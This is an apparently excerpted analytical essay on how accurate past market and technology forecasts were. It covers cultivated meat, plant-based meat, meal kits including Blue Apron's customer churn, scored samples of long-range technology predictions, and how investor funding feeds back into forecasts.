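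The averaging method hid some of that disagreement. Rethink Priorities converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back. This gives small probabilities more weight than a plain average does. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found the method sound but the presentation misleading. Two of the six forecasters gave sales above 50 million tons a probability of more than 40%, but the published figure was 9%. If both had said exactly 40%, the other four would each have had to say about 4% for the method to give 9%. The plain average would then have been about 16%.

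Manheim wrote for The Unjournal, which pays specialists to review research in public. His main objection was that the project treated cultivated meat as a cheap mass product from the start. Electric cars began as luxury goods, and sales of expensive cultivated quail or salmon could pay for the first factories in the same way. He also criticized the panel's small size and the lack of discussion between its members, since discussion tends to improve forecasts. The background notes overstated CE Delft's price for one growth factor a thousandfold. He agreed that sales would probably stay below 100,000 tons in 2031, but he thought 46% by 2051 was far too low.

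Seinkmane (2025), in the companion *Evaluation 2*, argued that the forecasts were out of date. By then regulators had approved at least eight products, companies claimed costs below $20 per kilogram, and total funding had passed $3 billion. Her best example is the number of researchers. The panel gave a 52% chance that more than 250 people would be researching cultivated meat in 2036. The Good Food Institute listed 60 when the panel made its forecast and more than 230 by the end of 2025, so the field will probably pass that number years before 2036. The funding total is weaker evidence against the panel because the panel's question also required leading biotechnology investors to take part.

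Events since those evaluations have mostly supported the panel's low forecasts for 2031. Manheim had expected new factories to provide evidence within a year, and both he and Seinkmane had cited work connected with Believer Meats, which closed a few months later. Nobody publishes total production, but it is clearly tiny. If companies sold 100 tons in 2025, which may be an overestimate, sales would have to more than triple every year to pass 100,000 tons in 2031.

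The number of vessels needed to produce 100,000 tons a year is another obstacle. Vow has reported a single harvest of about half a ton. If a 20,000-liter vessel yielded that much every week, it would make about 25 tons a year, and 4,000 vessels would be needed. At Humbird's maximum density, about 400 would be enough. Companies would have to finance and build nearly all of them within five years, with investment at its lowest level in years. Even 15% now looks a little high for 2031. These obstacles don't settle the 2051 numbers, for which Manheim's argument about luxury products is stronger.

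### Market forecasts for plant-based meat

Beyond Meat, a Californian maker of pea-protein burgers, sold shares to the public in May 2019, and their price more than doubled on the first day. Banks and consultancies published very large forecasts that year. Barclays wrote that alternative meat sales could grow from $14 billion to $140 billion in a decade. UBS expected plant-based meat sales to grow from $4.6 billion in 2018 to $85 billion in 2030. Kearney expected new plant-based products to have 10% of a $1.2 trillion world meat market as early as 2025. In 2021, Bloomberg Intelligence projected that plant-based meat sales would rise from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $74 billion in 2030.

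The research firm Euromonitor estimates that world retail sales of plant-based meat and seafood rose from $2.2 billion in 2015 to $6.6 billion in 2025, according to the plant-based edition of the *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026). Only Kearney's forecast was for 2025. For the others, the table shows what 2025 sales would have been if sales had grown at a steady rate toward each forecast's final figure.

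| Forecast | Final figure | Implied sales in 2025 | Implied ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, 2019 | $120 billion in 2025 | $120 billion | 18 |
| Barclays, 2019 | $140 billion in 2029 | $56 billion | 8 |
| UBS, 2019 | $85 billion in 2030 | $25 billion | 4 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2021 | $74 billion in 2030 | $18 billion | 3 |

These ratios are rough because Euromonitor's figure leaves out restaurants and Barclays' forecast included other kinds of alternative meat. But even if restaurants had sold as much as shops, the total would have been about $13 billion, and all four forecasts would still have been too high. Barclays also started from an estimate of the current market three times as large as UBS's, which accounts for much of the difference between their forecasts.

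Sales could in theory still reach the forecasts for 2030, but they would have to grow by about 67% a year to match UBS's and 62% a year to match Bloomberg's. Between 2015 and 2025 they grew by about 12% a year, before adjusting for inflation. That is good growth for a food category, but it's less than half the rate that any of the three growth forecasts required. Companies had built factories expecting the faster growth.

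US retail sales of plant-based meat grew for several years but have since fallen. Good Food Institute's *Growth and challenges in the sector* gives sales of $682 million in 2017 and $1.2 billion in 2023. In 2025 they fell by 10% to $1 billion, according to AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*. The number of packages sold fell by 11% in both 2024 and 2025, or about 21% over the two years. Restaurants and cafeterias have not made up the difference. The Good Food Institute found that their large distributors' sales of plant-based proteins, including tofu, fell by 7% in dollars and 5% by weight.

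Beyond Meat's revenue was still falling in the third quarter of 2026, down 8% from a year earlier (*Beyond Meat Q3 Loss Narrows; Revenue Declines 8%*, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had recovered to 19.3%, its highest in five years (DeLuca, *Beyond's Turnaround Takes Shape as Margins Rebound, Sales Slide*, 2026).

### Why sales fell short

Three of the four forecasts in the table came out in 2019, before the pandemic began, so the popular explanation that forecasters mistook a pandemic peak for a trend can't account for them. US retail sales jumped by about 45% in 2020, to $1.4 billion, when people cooked at home and meat was sometimes scarce. They stayed near that level for two years and then fell. Extending the growth of 2017 to 2020 would have given about $4.6 billion for 2025, nearly five times the actual figure. Leaving out 2020 would have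 made the error much smaller, but the result, about $2.7 billion, would still have been far too high.

Price is a more plausible explanation. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the investment firm Blue Horizon predicted that plant-based products would match animal products in taste, texture and price in 2023. In 2023, American shoppers paid roughly three-quarters more per pound for plant-based meat than for ordinary meat. In Germany, the supermarket chain Lidl cut the prices of many of its plant-based products that year to match the animal versions. Mishra (2026) reports that German sales of plant-based food, including milk and cheese, rose by 3.1% in 2025, while sales in Britain and the Netherlands fell. This fits the price explanation, but the growth was modest, and other differences between the countries could account for it.

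Plant-based milk is the best evidence that a substitute can succeed without being cheaper. The Institute of Food Technologists (IFT) notes that it costs no less than dairy milk but has won a mid-teens percentage of US milk sales by value, because people enjoy it. It also has advantages that plant-based burgers lack. Many people can't digest lactose, and milk often goes into coffee or cereal, where small differences in taste matter less.

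In blind tests that the nonprofit NECTAR published in 2025, about 30% of tasters liked the average plant-based meat product, compared with about two-thirds for the animal version. Some products came close to real meat, but the average still matters because someone whose first plant-based burger is disappointing may not try a better brand. US spending on ordinary meat and seafood rose by 4% in 2024, according to AgFunderNews' *Plant-based meat by numbers*, while plant-based meat was losing customers.

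The large forecasts depended most on repeat purchases, which both taste and price affect. About 13% of US households bought plant-based meat in 2024. The Consumer Daily reports that the average household that bought it in 2025 purchased 11.7 packages that year, or about one a month. If every American household had bought it at that rate, retail sales would have been about $7.7 billion, or roughly 7% of what Americans spend on meat in shops. Even if every household bought it, people would have had to eat it more often than existing customers do to reach the 10% that Kearney expected worldwide.

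Sources disagree on whether Americans are giving up plant-based meat or just buying less of it. The Good Food Institute says the share of households that buy it has stabilized. The food industry association FMI, whose figures IFT cites, found that the number of buying households fell by 17.2% in 2024. Total packages sold fell by only 11%, so if FMI is right, the remaining households bought about 7% more packages each, and a company could have a smaller but loyal group of customers. If the institute is right, the typical customer is losing interest, and getting more people to try the product would do little for long-term sales.

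## Meal kits: growth forecasts and lost subscribers

Many people who tried plant-based meat didn't keep buying it. Meal-kit sellers had the same problem, and it cost them more. A meal kit is a box of recipes and the fresh ingredients for them, already measured out. Customers usually subscribe and keep receiving boxes until they skip a week or cancel. The business began in Sweden in 2007 and reached the United States in 2012. By late 2016 investors had put $650 million into meal-kit start-ups, according to Mother Jones' *People Are Flocking to Meal-Kit Services* (2016), and much of that money was spent on discounts and advertising.

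Some of the forecasts for the whole market turned out well, but Blue Apron, the US market leader when they were published, lost more than 99% of its value.

### Market forecasts and later sales

Technomic (2016), a firm that advises food companies, estimated worldwide meal kit sales at just over $1 billion in 2015, with nearly 40% in the United States. It forecast more than $10 billion worldwide by 2020 and a tenfold rise in US sales over five years, which implies US sales of about $4 billion. In *Sales of meal kit subscriptions surge and show no sign of slowing* (FoodNavigator-USA, 2016), one of its principals said that companies had at least doubled their business in 2015. Tenfold growth over five years works out to 58% a year, so Technomic was expecting growth to slow considerably.

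*Consumer convenience sprouts growth of meal kit industry* (Gerrard, 2016) reported that the research firm Packaged Facts expected US meal kit sales of about $1.5 billion in 2016. A year later, Packaged Facts (2017) announced that the market had "mushroomed to $5 billion". The report behind the announcement, *Meal Kits Delivery Services in the U.S., 2nd Edition*, puts sales at $4.65 billion for 2017 and projects growth of 20% a year, to $11.6 billion by 2022.

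Coresight Research's *US Meal-Kit Market* (Das, 2021) estimates US sales at $5.8 billion in 2020, up 68.5% in one year, and forecasts $6.9 billion for 2021. The following year's report (NH, 2022) puts 2021 sales at $8.1 billion and forecasts 16.1% growth in 2022. *Meal Kits* (Mascaraque, 2023) gives Euromonitor's estimate that the world market reached $14 billion in 2022, up 13%, which implies about $12.4 billion in 2021. If the world market grew as fast as the US market in 2021, it was worth about $9 billion in 2020.

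| Forecast | Market and year | Forecast sales | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technomic, 2016 | US, 2020 | about $4 billion | $5.8 billion | 0.7 |
| Technomic, 2016 | World, 2020 | over $10 billion | about $9 billion | 1.1 |
| Packaged Facts, 2017 | US, 2022 | $11.6 billion | about $9.4 billion | 1.2 |
| Coresight, 2021 | US, 2021 | $6.9 billion | $8.1 billion | 0.9 |

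These errors are small for a young industry, though the comparison is rough. The later estimates may include kits that supermarkets sell in their stores, which Technomic left out, and the US figure for 2022 is itself a forecast made in the middle of that year.

Technomic's US forecast would have been good without the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2016 or 2017. Sales rose from $2.6 billion in 2017 (Packaged Facts' later estimate) to about $3.4 billion in 2019 (Coresight's estimate), or 15% a year. At that rate, they would have reached $4.0 billion in 2020.

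Packaged Facts was lucky, because at 15% growth a year the US market would have reached only about $5.2 billion in 2022, less than half the firm's forecast. Most of the error came from its estimate of the market's size in 2017, which it cut from $4.65 billion to $2.6 billion in the next edition of its report (summarized by bakenet.eu). That edition also said growth would be more modest than the firm had expected.

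Readers could have spotted the problem in July 2017. If sales had been $1.5 billion in 2016, they would have had to triple in a year. Blue Apron had about half the market in 2016, and its revenue in the first quarter of 2017 was up only 42%. The error may have come from the report's survey, which found that 17% of American adults, or about 43 million people, received meal kits from delivery services. Blue Apron had one million customers.

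### How churn limits a subscription business

Churn is the share of subscribers who leave each month. Suppose a company signs up 100,000 people a month and 10% of its subscribers leave each month. At first almost nobody is there to leave, so the total climbs quickly, to about 718,000 after a year. As the total rises, so does the number who leave. At one million subscribers, 100,000 leave each month, exactly as many as join, and growth stops. In general the total levels off at

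subscribers = people who join each month ÷ churn

This company grows by 28% in its second year and hardly at all after that, although nothing about the product or the customers has changed. A forecast that extended the first year's growth would be far too high.

If the company then cuts its advertising and only 50,000 people join each month, the total falls to about 766,000 after six months and 641,000 after a year, and continues towards 500,000. A subscription company therefore has to keep paying for new customers just to stay the same size.

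That is worth doing only if the unit economics are positive, meaning that a customer brings in more than it costs to win and serve them. With monthly churn of 10%, the average subscriber stays ten months. If each brings in $8 a month after the cost of food and delivery, the total is $80. If winning a subscriber costs $100, the company loses $20 on each one, or $2 million a month, and growing faster increases the loss. To make money at these prices, it would need monthly churn below 8%.

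### Blue Apron's customers and marketing

Blue Apron's revenue grew from $78 million in 2014 to $795 million in 2016, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), a draft of the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. Its yearly marketing costs grew from $14 million to $144 million over the same period. It made small profits in the first two quarters of 2016 but lost $55 million over the full year.

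The table combines that document with the company's later results.

| Quarter | Marketing | Customers | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first | $25 million | 649,000 | $265 |
| 2016, second | $32 million | 766,000 | $264 |
| 2016, third | $50 million | 907,000 | $227 |
| 2016, fourth | $37 million | 879,000 | $246 |
| 2017, first | $61 million | 1,036,000 | $236 |
| 2017, second | $35 million | 943,000 | $251 |

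In the third quarter of 2016, Blue Apron raised its marketing spending by more than half and offered new customers bigger discounts. It gained 141,000 customers, but its revenue rose by less than 2%. When it spent less the next quarter, the number of customers fell. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2017. Some of the 9% fall in customers in the second quarter of 2017 may have been seasonal, since people cook less on a schedule in summer (24/7 Wall St., 2017), but in the same quarter of 2016 the number had risen by 18%.

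Blue Apron did not publish its churn rate, and the figures it did publish made customers look more loyal than they were. Its customer count included everyone who had paid for at least one order in the quarter, even those who had already quit. It also reported that 92% of its 2016 revenue came from repeat orders. But if every customer ordered twelve boxes and then quit, eleven of every twelve orders, or 92%, would still be repeat orders.

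Blue Apron put its average cost of winning a customer at $94. NextView, a venture capital firm, compared this with the $410 of revenue that the average customer had brought in after six months. But food, packing and delivery took 67% of revenue in 2016, and technology, offices and other overhead took another 21%. That left about $50 of the $410, little more than half the cost of winning the customer. Customers who stayed longer brought in more, so the average customer may eventually have paid back the $94, but Blue Apron needed many customers who stayed longer and wasn't finding them.

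### What outsiders knew about repeat purchases

A year before Blue Apron's share offering, Bloomberg Second Measure's *Blue Apron* analysed card payments up to May 2016 and found that only 28% of the company's customers still subscribed six months after their first purchase. At two competitors, HelloFresh and Plated, 16% did. In the worked example above, with churn of 10% a month, 53% would remain after six months.

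That October, another data firm, 1010data, found that only about 10% of Blue Apron's customers remained after six months. Perishable News' *Meal-Kit Customers Dine And Dash* contrasts this with chief executive Matt Salzberg's statement that customers "who stick with us" ordered week after week, though both could be true. In June 2017 the research firm S3 Partners estimated that 60% of new subscribers quit after six months (WBUR's *Blue Apron IPO Comes Amid Struggle To Retain Customers* (2017)). The estimates differ widely, perhaps because the firms had different rules for when to count a customer who skips several weeks as lost, but all the estimates show most new customers leaving within six months.

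Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at Emory University, showed that anyone could get a similar answer from the company's own filing. Blue Apron had spent about $270 million on marketing from the start of 2014 to March 2017. At $94 per customer, that would have brought in about 2.9 million customers. Only one million were left, so the company had lost about 1.9 million. The Spoon reports these figures from his analysis. McCarthy used a statistical model of when customers left to estimate that about 70% went within six months. He also found that newer customers cost more to win and spent less, according to Business Insider, so the $94 average made further growth look more profitable than it would be.

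Shortly before the offering, Blue Apron planned to sell shares at $15 to $17, which would have valued it at about $3 billion. McCarthy told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, that he posted his analysis about four days after the company set that range, and that the company cut it to $10 to $11 five days later. Many people blamed the cut on Amazon's agreement to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods, but Amazon had announced that deal on June 16, 2017, before Blue Apron set the higher range, so the bankers already knew about it. They may still have misjudged how much it would worry investors, and the timing alone doesn't prove that McCarthy's analysis caused the cut.

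McCarthy was valuing one company. Market forecasters seem to have made little use of the same evidence before Blue Apron's sales declined. Technomic published its forecast five months before the card data came out, but Packaged Facts could have used the data. In July 2017 it still projected robust growth despite Blue Apron's disappointing stock offering, partly because it expected Amazon to sell more meal kits, CStore Decisions reported. Its survey found that 97% of current subscribers were still with the service they had first joined, according to Food Dive, but a survey of current subscribers leaves out everyone who has quit. Packaged Facts made retention a central point only in the next edition of its report, when the leading company was already shrinking.

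The consultancy L.E.K. came closer. In *Why a Shakeout in the Meal Kit Industry Is Likely*, Wilson and Steingoltz put the market's growth at 25% a year but expected many of the companies to fail or merge. They were right about the failures and mergers, several of which happened before the pandemic.

### From the share offering to the sale

Blue Apron went public in June 2017 at $10 a share and raised $300 million (Renaissance Capital's *Blue Apron prices IPO at $10* (2017)). Its revenue reached $881 million that year, then fell to $668 million in 2018 and $455 million in 2019. By the end of 2019 it had about 350,000 customers, a third of its peak. In February 2020 it said it didn't have the money for its turnaround plan and might have to sell itself.

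The pandemic then kept Blue Apron going for three more years. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was 22% higher than a year before, but the US market as a whole grew three times as fast over the year. Coresight estimates that Blue Apron's share of that market fell from about 34% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. In September 2023 Wonder, a food delivery company, agreed to buy Blue Apron for about $103 million, or $13 a share. Investors in the 2017 offering had paid the equivalent of $1,800 for each of these shares, because Blue Apron had since twice merged its shares into fewer, more valuable ones.

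An investor who correctly believed Technomic's market forecast could therefore have bought shares in Blue Apron, then the market leader, and lost almost all of the investment. Most of the growth went to HelloFresh, a Berlin company whose early US customer retention had looked worse than Blue Apron's.

### HelloFresh after the pandemic

HelloFresh's revenue rose from €1.8 billion in 2019 to €7.6 billion in 2022. Its US sales doubled in the last quarter of 2020, when it had 2.6 million US customers. Coresight's forecast for 2021 was too low because its analysts expected the surge to fade sooner than it did.

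HelloFresh, by contrast, projected too much revenue. It once forecast €10 billion by 2025, according to Food Industry Network's *HelloFresh hit by sales slump as people lose appetite for meal kits*, but took in €6.8 billion. The forecast was about 1.5 times the actual revenue, even though that revenue included the ready-to-eat meals HelloFresh had added since 2020. Revenue from meal kits alone fell by 15% in 2025, to €4.7 billion (HelloFresh's *Annual Report 2025*).

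Much of the fall was deliberate. Alpha Spread reports that HelloFresh cut its marketing spending by more than €200 million in 2025, and orders fell by about 12%. Its operating profit, before depreciation and some other costs, rose by 14%. Similarly, a company that loses $20 on each new subscriber would shrink but lose less money if it signed up half as many. Other cost savings also contributed to HelloFresh's rise in profit.

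On a call with investors in March 2026, managers said that customers with more than 50 past orders now placed 51% of meal-kit orders, up from 13% in 2022 (Platform Aeronaut). They took this as a sign of a healthy core of customers, but part of the increase would have happened even if nobody had become more loyal. Someone who orders four times a quarter, as Blue Apron's customers did on average, needs about three years to reach 50 orders, so few people who joined in the pandemic could have done so by 2022. The share of long-standing customers also rises when a company recruits fewer new ones.

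The recovery that HelloFresh expected in 2026 hasn't come. It had forecast that revenue would fall by at most 6%, after adjusting for exchange rates. In September it lowered this forecast to a fall of 9% to 11% and also cut its profit forecast, according to trend's *Hellofresh kappt Umsatz- und Gewinnziel* (2026). Analysts were also too optimistic, since they still expected a fall of nearly 7% with almost three-quarters of the year gone. In the third quarter, revenue fell by 11.3% and the number of orders by 17.9%, according to *HelloFresh SE* (2026).

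Market-research firms have kept forecasting rapid growth. GII Research lists a report that values the world market at $12 billion in 2024 and projects 11% annual growth, to $23 billion in 2030. HelloFresh's meal kits made up about half of that $12 billion. HelloFresh shrank in 2025, so the other sellers' combined sales would have had to grow by about a third for the market to grow by 11%.

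## How accurate technology forecasts have been in larger samples

Solar power and the other four industries are not a random sample, so they may make forecasters look worse than they usually are. A fairer test is to take a large set of old forecasts and score every one that is clear enough to check. Researchers have done this several times, and the share of forecasts that were right ranged from about one in eight to about four in five.

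| Forecasts | Number scored | Years ahead | Counted as right if | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reports by governments, the UN and research institutes, 1964–2000 | 435 | 10 or more | It happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book | 100 | 33 | A panel rated it a good prediction on average | about 45% |
| Five works on warfare in 2020, 1991–2000 | 81 | 20–29 | Experts judged it at least half true | 81% |
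| Nonfiction by three science fiction writers | 389 | 30 or more | Graders judged it correct | 44% |
| *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of breakthroughs, 2001–2005 | 33 | 10–14 | Yearly sales exceeded $10 billion | 12% |

### Forecasts with dates

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) has the largest sample. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, commissioned the study to learn how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more, and chose 17 documents for it. One document only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, and Mullins's team found enough evidence to judge 435 of them.

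A forecast counted as right if its error was no more than 30% of the horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to come between 1997 and 2003. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level about five years late. The forecast would still count as right, because the rule allows an error of more than eight years over a 28-year horizon.

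About 35% of the forecasts were right, compared with 21% for Mullins's estimate of random guessing. The share was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. It probably stayed level because the scoring rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts, with a margin of three years at a horizon of ten and nine years at a horizon of thirty. For the random guesses, Mullins assumes that an event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years. A random date would then be right 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast (7 years out of 59) and 32% of the time for a thirty-year one (19 out of 59), so a success rate of about 35% is three times as good as guessing at ten years but barely better at thirty. Open Philanthropy finds this kind of baseline unconvincing, and the 59 years are fairly arbitrary, but any fixed span would give the same pattern.

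*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that used the same 30% rule, did find that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives that study's share of correct forecasts as 38% to 39% for horizons up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Yet 37% of the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample were right, and all of them had horizons of at least ten years.

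The choice of documents may explain much of that gap. Two NASA reports supplied 65 of Mullins's forecasts, and 34 of those were right. A 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts supplied 61, and fewer than one in five were right. NASA was partly forecasting equipment it would fund itself, which is much easier than forecasting what others will invent.

Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts are too early about as often as they are too late. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasts for self-driving cars and cultivated meat, or with *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey whose author's impression was that past futurists judged feasibility fairly well but were often too optimistic about dates. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which excluded 187 of the 435 forecasts. Such an average would leave out Elon Musk's forecast of a million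 robotaxis in 2020. Some of the 187 were about quantities such as population, for which "late" means little, but leaving them all out must hide some of the most over-optimistic forecasts.

### Forecasts of what would be possible

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists and futurists rate each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate), and counted an average of 2 or better as right. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the forecasts with the best and worst ratings. The best include cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst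 include human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Getting 45 out of 100 such forecasts right over 33 years is arguably impressive, but Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected nearly everything on the list to happen. The book supports this reading, because it also lists "less likely" innovations with odds from about one in six to five in six, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that. If they had given each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

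Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five works, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average rating was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts scored at least 0.5.

Kott and Perconti set a low bar, counting a technology as available if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally. They chose not to score adoption because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, which depends more on politics than on engineering. This approach is sensible for a research laboratory deciding what to study, but it would also make a forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 entirely true, since Waymo was by then carrying passengers near Phoenix.

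For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked a firm called Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These writers are famous for their stories, so the sample could not have been chosen for its accuracy. Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens.

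These writers predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Across all three, 51% of the purely technical predictions were right, compared with 35% of the rest.

### Forecasts of what would matter commercially

*MIT Technology Review* publishes lists of emerging technologies that its editors expect to have a "profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up sales figures, mostly for 2015, for all 40 technologies on the 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists.

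| Yearly sales | Number of picks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Biometrics, smart power grids |
| $5–10 billion | 2 | Microphotonics |
| $1–5 billion | 6 | Natural language processing |
| $100 million–1 billion | 7 | Brain-machine interfaces |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Quantum wires, cell-phone viruses |
| Too vague to score | 7 | Universal translation |

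The editors also missed eight technologies that had passed $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). Funk thinks they relied too much on university researchers, and many of the picks sound more like research fields than products.

Funk's comparison is somewhat unfair to the magazine. He chose the eight missed technologies knowing that they had succeeded, and nobody knows how many of them another forecaster would have named in 2003. The sales figures come from market-research firms, whose estimates of even the current market can be far off, as Packaged Facts showed with meal kits. Ten to fourteen years may also be too short a period for judging the picks. Natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, would easily pass $10 billion now. Still, 14 of the 33 picks that Funk could score had sales of less than $100 million, which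 would fall short of even a more generous threshold.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference between 81% and 12% comes from scorers asking different questions. In an example from Mullins's scoring rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. Most of the forecasts that investors and governments care about are, like the second one, about how widely a technology will be used.

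Predicted launch dates for self-driving cars and cultivated meat had accuracy rates near the bottom of this range. None of the 18 predictions that Brooks could check came true, and 80 of the 90 in Dullaghan's collection failed. These forecasts, which were mostly about products going on sale, were much less accurate than Mullins's 35%, but about as accurate as the magazine's forecasts for large markets.

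One exception suggests that forecasting adoption is not hopeless. Kott and Perconti describe TechCast, a project in which experts estimate when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. In its validation studies, the average error at a ten-year horizon ranged from one year in one direction to three years in the other. But these studies apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30%, which are much weaker evidence than sales data.

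Scorers also differ in how they treat easy statements. Respondents to the RAND survey predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Heinlein got credit for saying there would be no time travel. In a 1981 study of mental health care, forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Most of the other samples have no such baseline, so a high score can mean either skill or a choice of safe subjects. Arb's graders tried to correct for this by rating how surprising each prediction was when the author made it. Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

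Many old predictions have no date. Arb's researchers usually assigned these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This method can count a prediction as wrong even if its author was thinking of a later century, or as right even if the technology arrived decades after the author expected it.

Accuracy figures vary considerably with how predictions are graded. Arb's 44% excludes 69 ambiguous predictions. Counting them all as wrong would lower the share right to 37%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 52%. Individual grades can also be disputed. In 1949, Heinlein said that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Arb's researchers marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. The first person reached space in 1961, so the objection is reasonable unless Heinlein meant trips for ordinary people. In *Automating Arb’s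 Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to score some of Asimov's predictions by nearly the same rules. The models' scores matched those of Arb's graders on seven of ten predictions and were generally harsher.

The widest disagreement is over the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His admirers often say that 86% of his predictions were right, but that figure includes some that came true a year or two late. A strict reader who checked the same list got 7%. Strict readings of other famous futurists give similarly low figures, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku (in part of a 1997 book) and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Karnofsky gives a middling result for Kurzweil. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, about as many were true or mostly true as were false. Of those about 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. Because Kurzweil made both sets in 1999,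 this is fairly good evidence that accuracy falls with the horizon.

### Whether computing is easier to forecast

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in three of these samples. In *The Year 2000*, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50% in any other field. In the military sample, forecasts about sensing, cyber and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and platforms (vehicles and aircraft) averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at a visible target had the lowest average, 0.50. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic systems were more accurate than the rest, but they couldn't tell why from their data.

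Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because it followed a steady trend. Computing was already getting cheaper and more powerful by 1967, and this continued for decades. Funk's results fit this explanation, since all four of the magazine's large successes depended on better chips or a faster internet. Cellulosic ethanol and cultivated meat had no trend of that length behind them when companies announced their dates. But a trend only helps if forecasters use it. Official projections for solar panels were far too low, even though solar panels had one of the best-documented cost trends of any product.

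This is some reason to trust forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, since AI relies on the same improvements in computing. It is a much weaker reason to trust forecasts of how many people will use these systems. Forecasts of self-driving cars, which are both a computing and a robotic technology, were much further off on the number of robotaxis than on the date of the first one.

Old forecasts of AI itself are also hard to learn from because so many are vague. One from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, so the forecast was right if playing chess well is enough, but probably wrong if the machine also had to hold a conversation.

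Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, is more hopeful. He sees the science fiction writers' record as support for taking such forecasts seriously. He reasons that if writers who were mostly guessing got nearly half their predictions right, people who spend thousands of hours on the question should do at least as well. But this assumes that effort improves accuracy, and RAND's 1964 survey, a serious attempt to pool expert opinion, had one of the worst records in Mullins's sample. Karnofsky's more modest claim, that even a 50% hit rate would justify paying attention, avoids that assumption but still requires today's AI forecasts to resemble Asimov's more than Heinlein's, which nobody can check yet.

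Even a correct forecast of a computing trend can lead to a wrong forecast of how people will respond to it. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected phone lines to keep getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't consider that people who had one might not want more lines at home.

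## How investment money affects forecasts and outcomes

Few of the forecasters in those samples were trying to raise money, but founders of young companies usually are. Their forecasts can attract investment that raises sales, at least for a while. Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, said that it was "losing money fast on purpose" to build its brand, and that its revenue was growing by 40% a month. At that rate, revenue would multiply by 57 in a year. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount in *Bubbles and Crashes* that eToys's share price fell from $86 to $6.25 by November. The company could no longer raise the money it needed, and it closed in March 2001.

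### The loop between forecasts and funding

A founder forecasts a large market, and investors who believe the forecast put money into the company. The company spends it on factories, advertising and discounts, and sales rise. Other investors take the rise as evidence for the forecast and pay more for the next batch of shares, so the company can spend more. This continues until investors stop buying shares, either because they lose faith in the company or because money becomes scarce everywhere, as it did in 2008.

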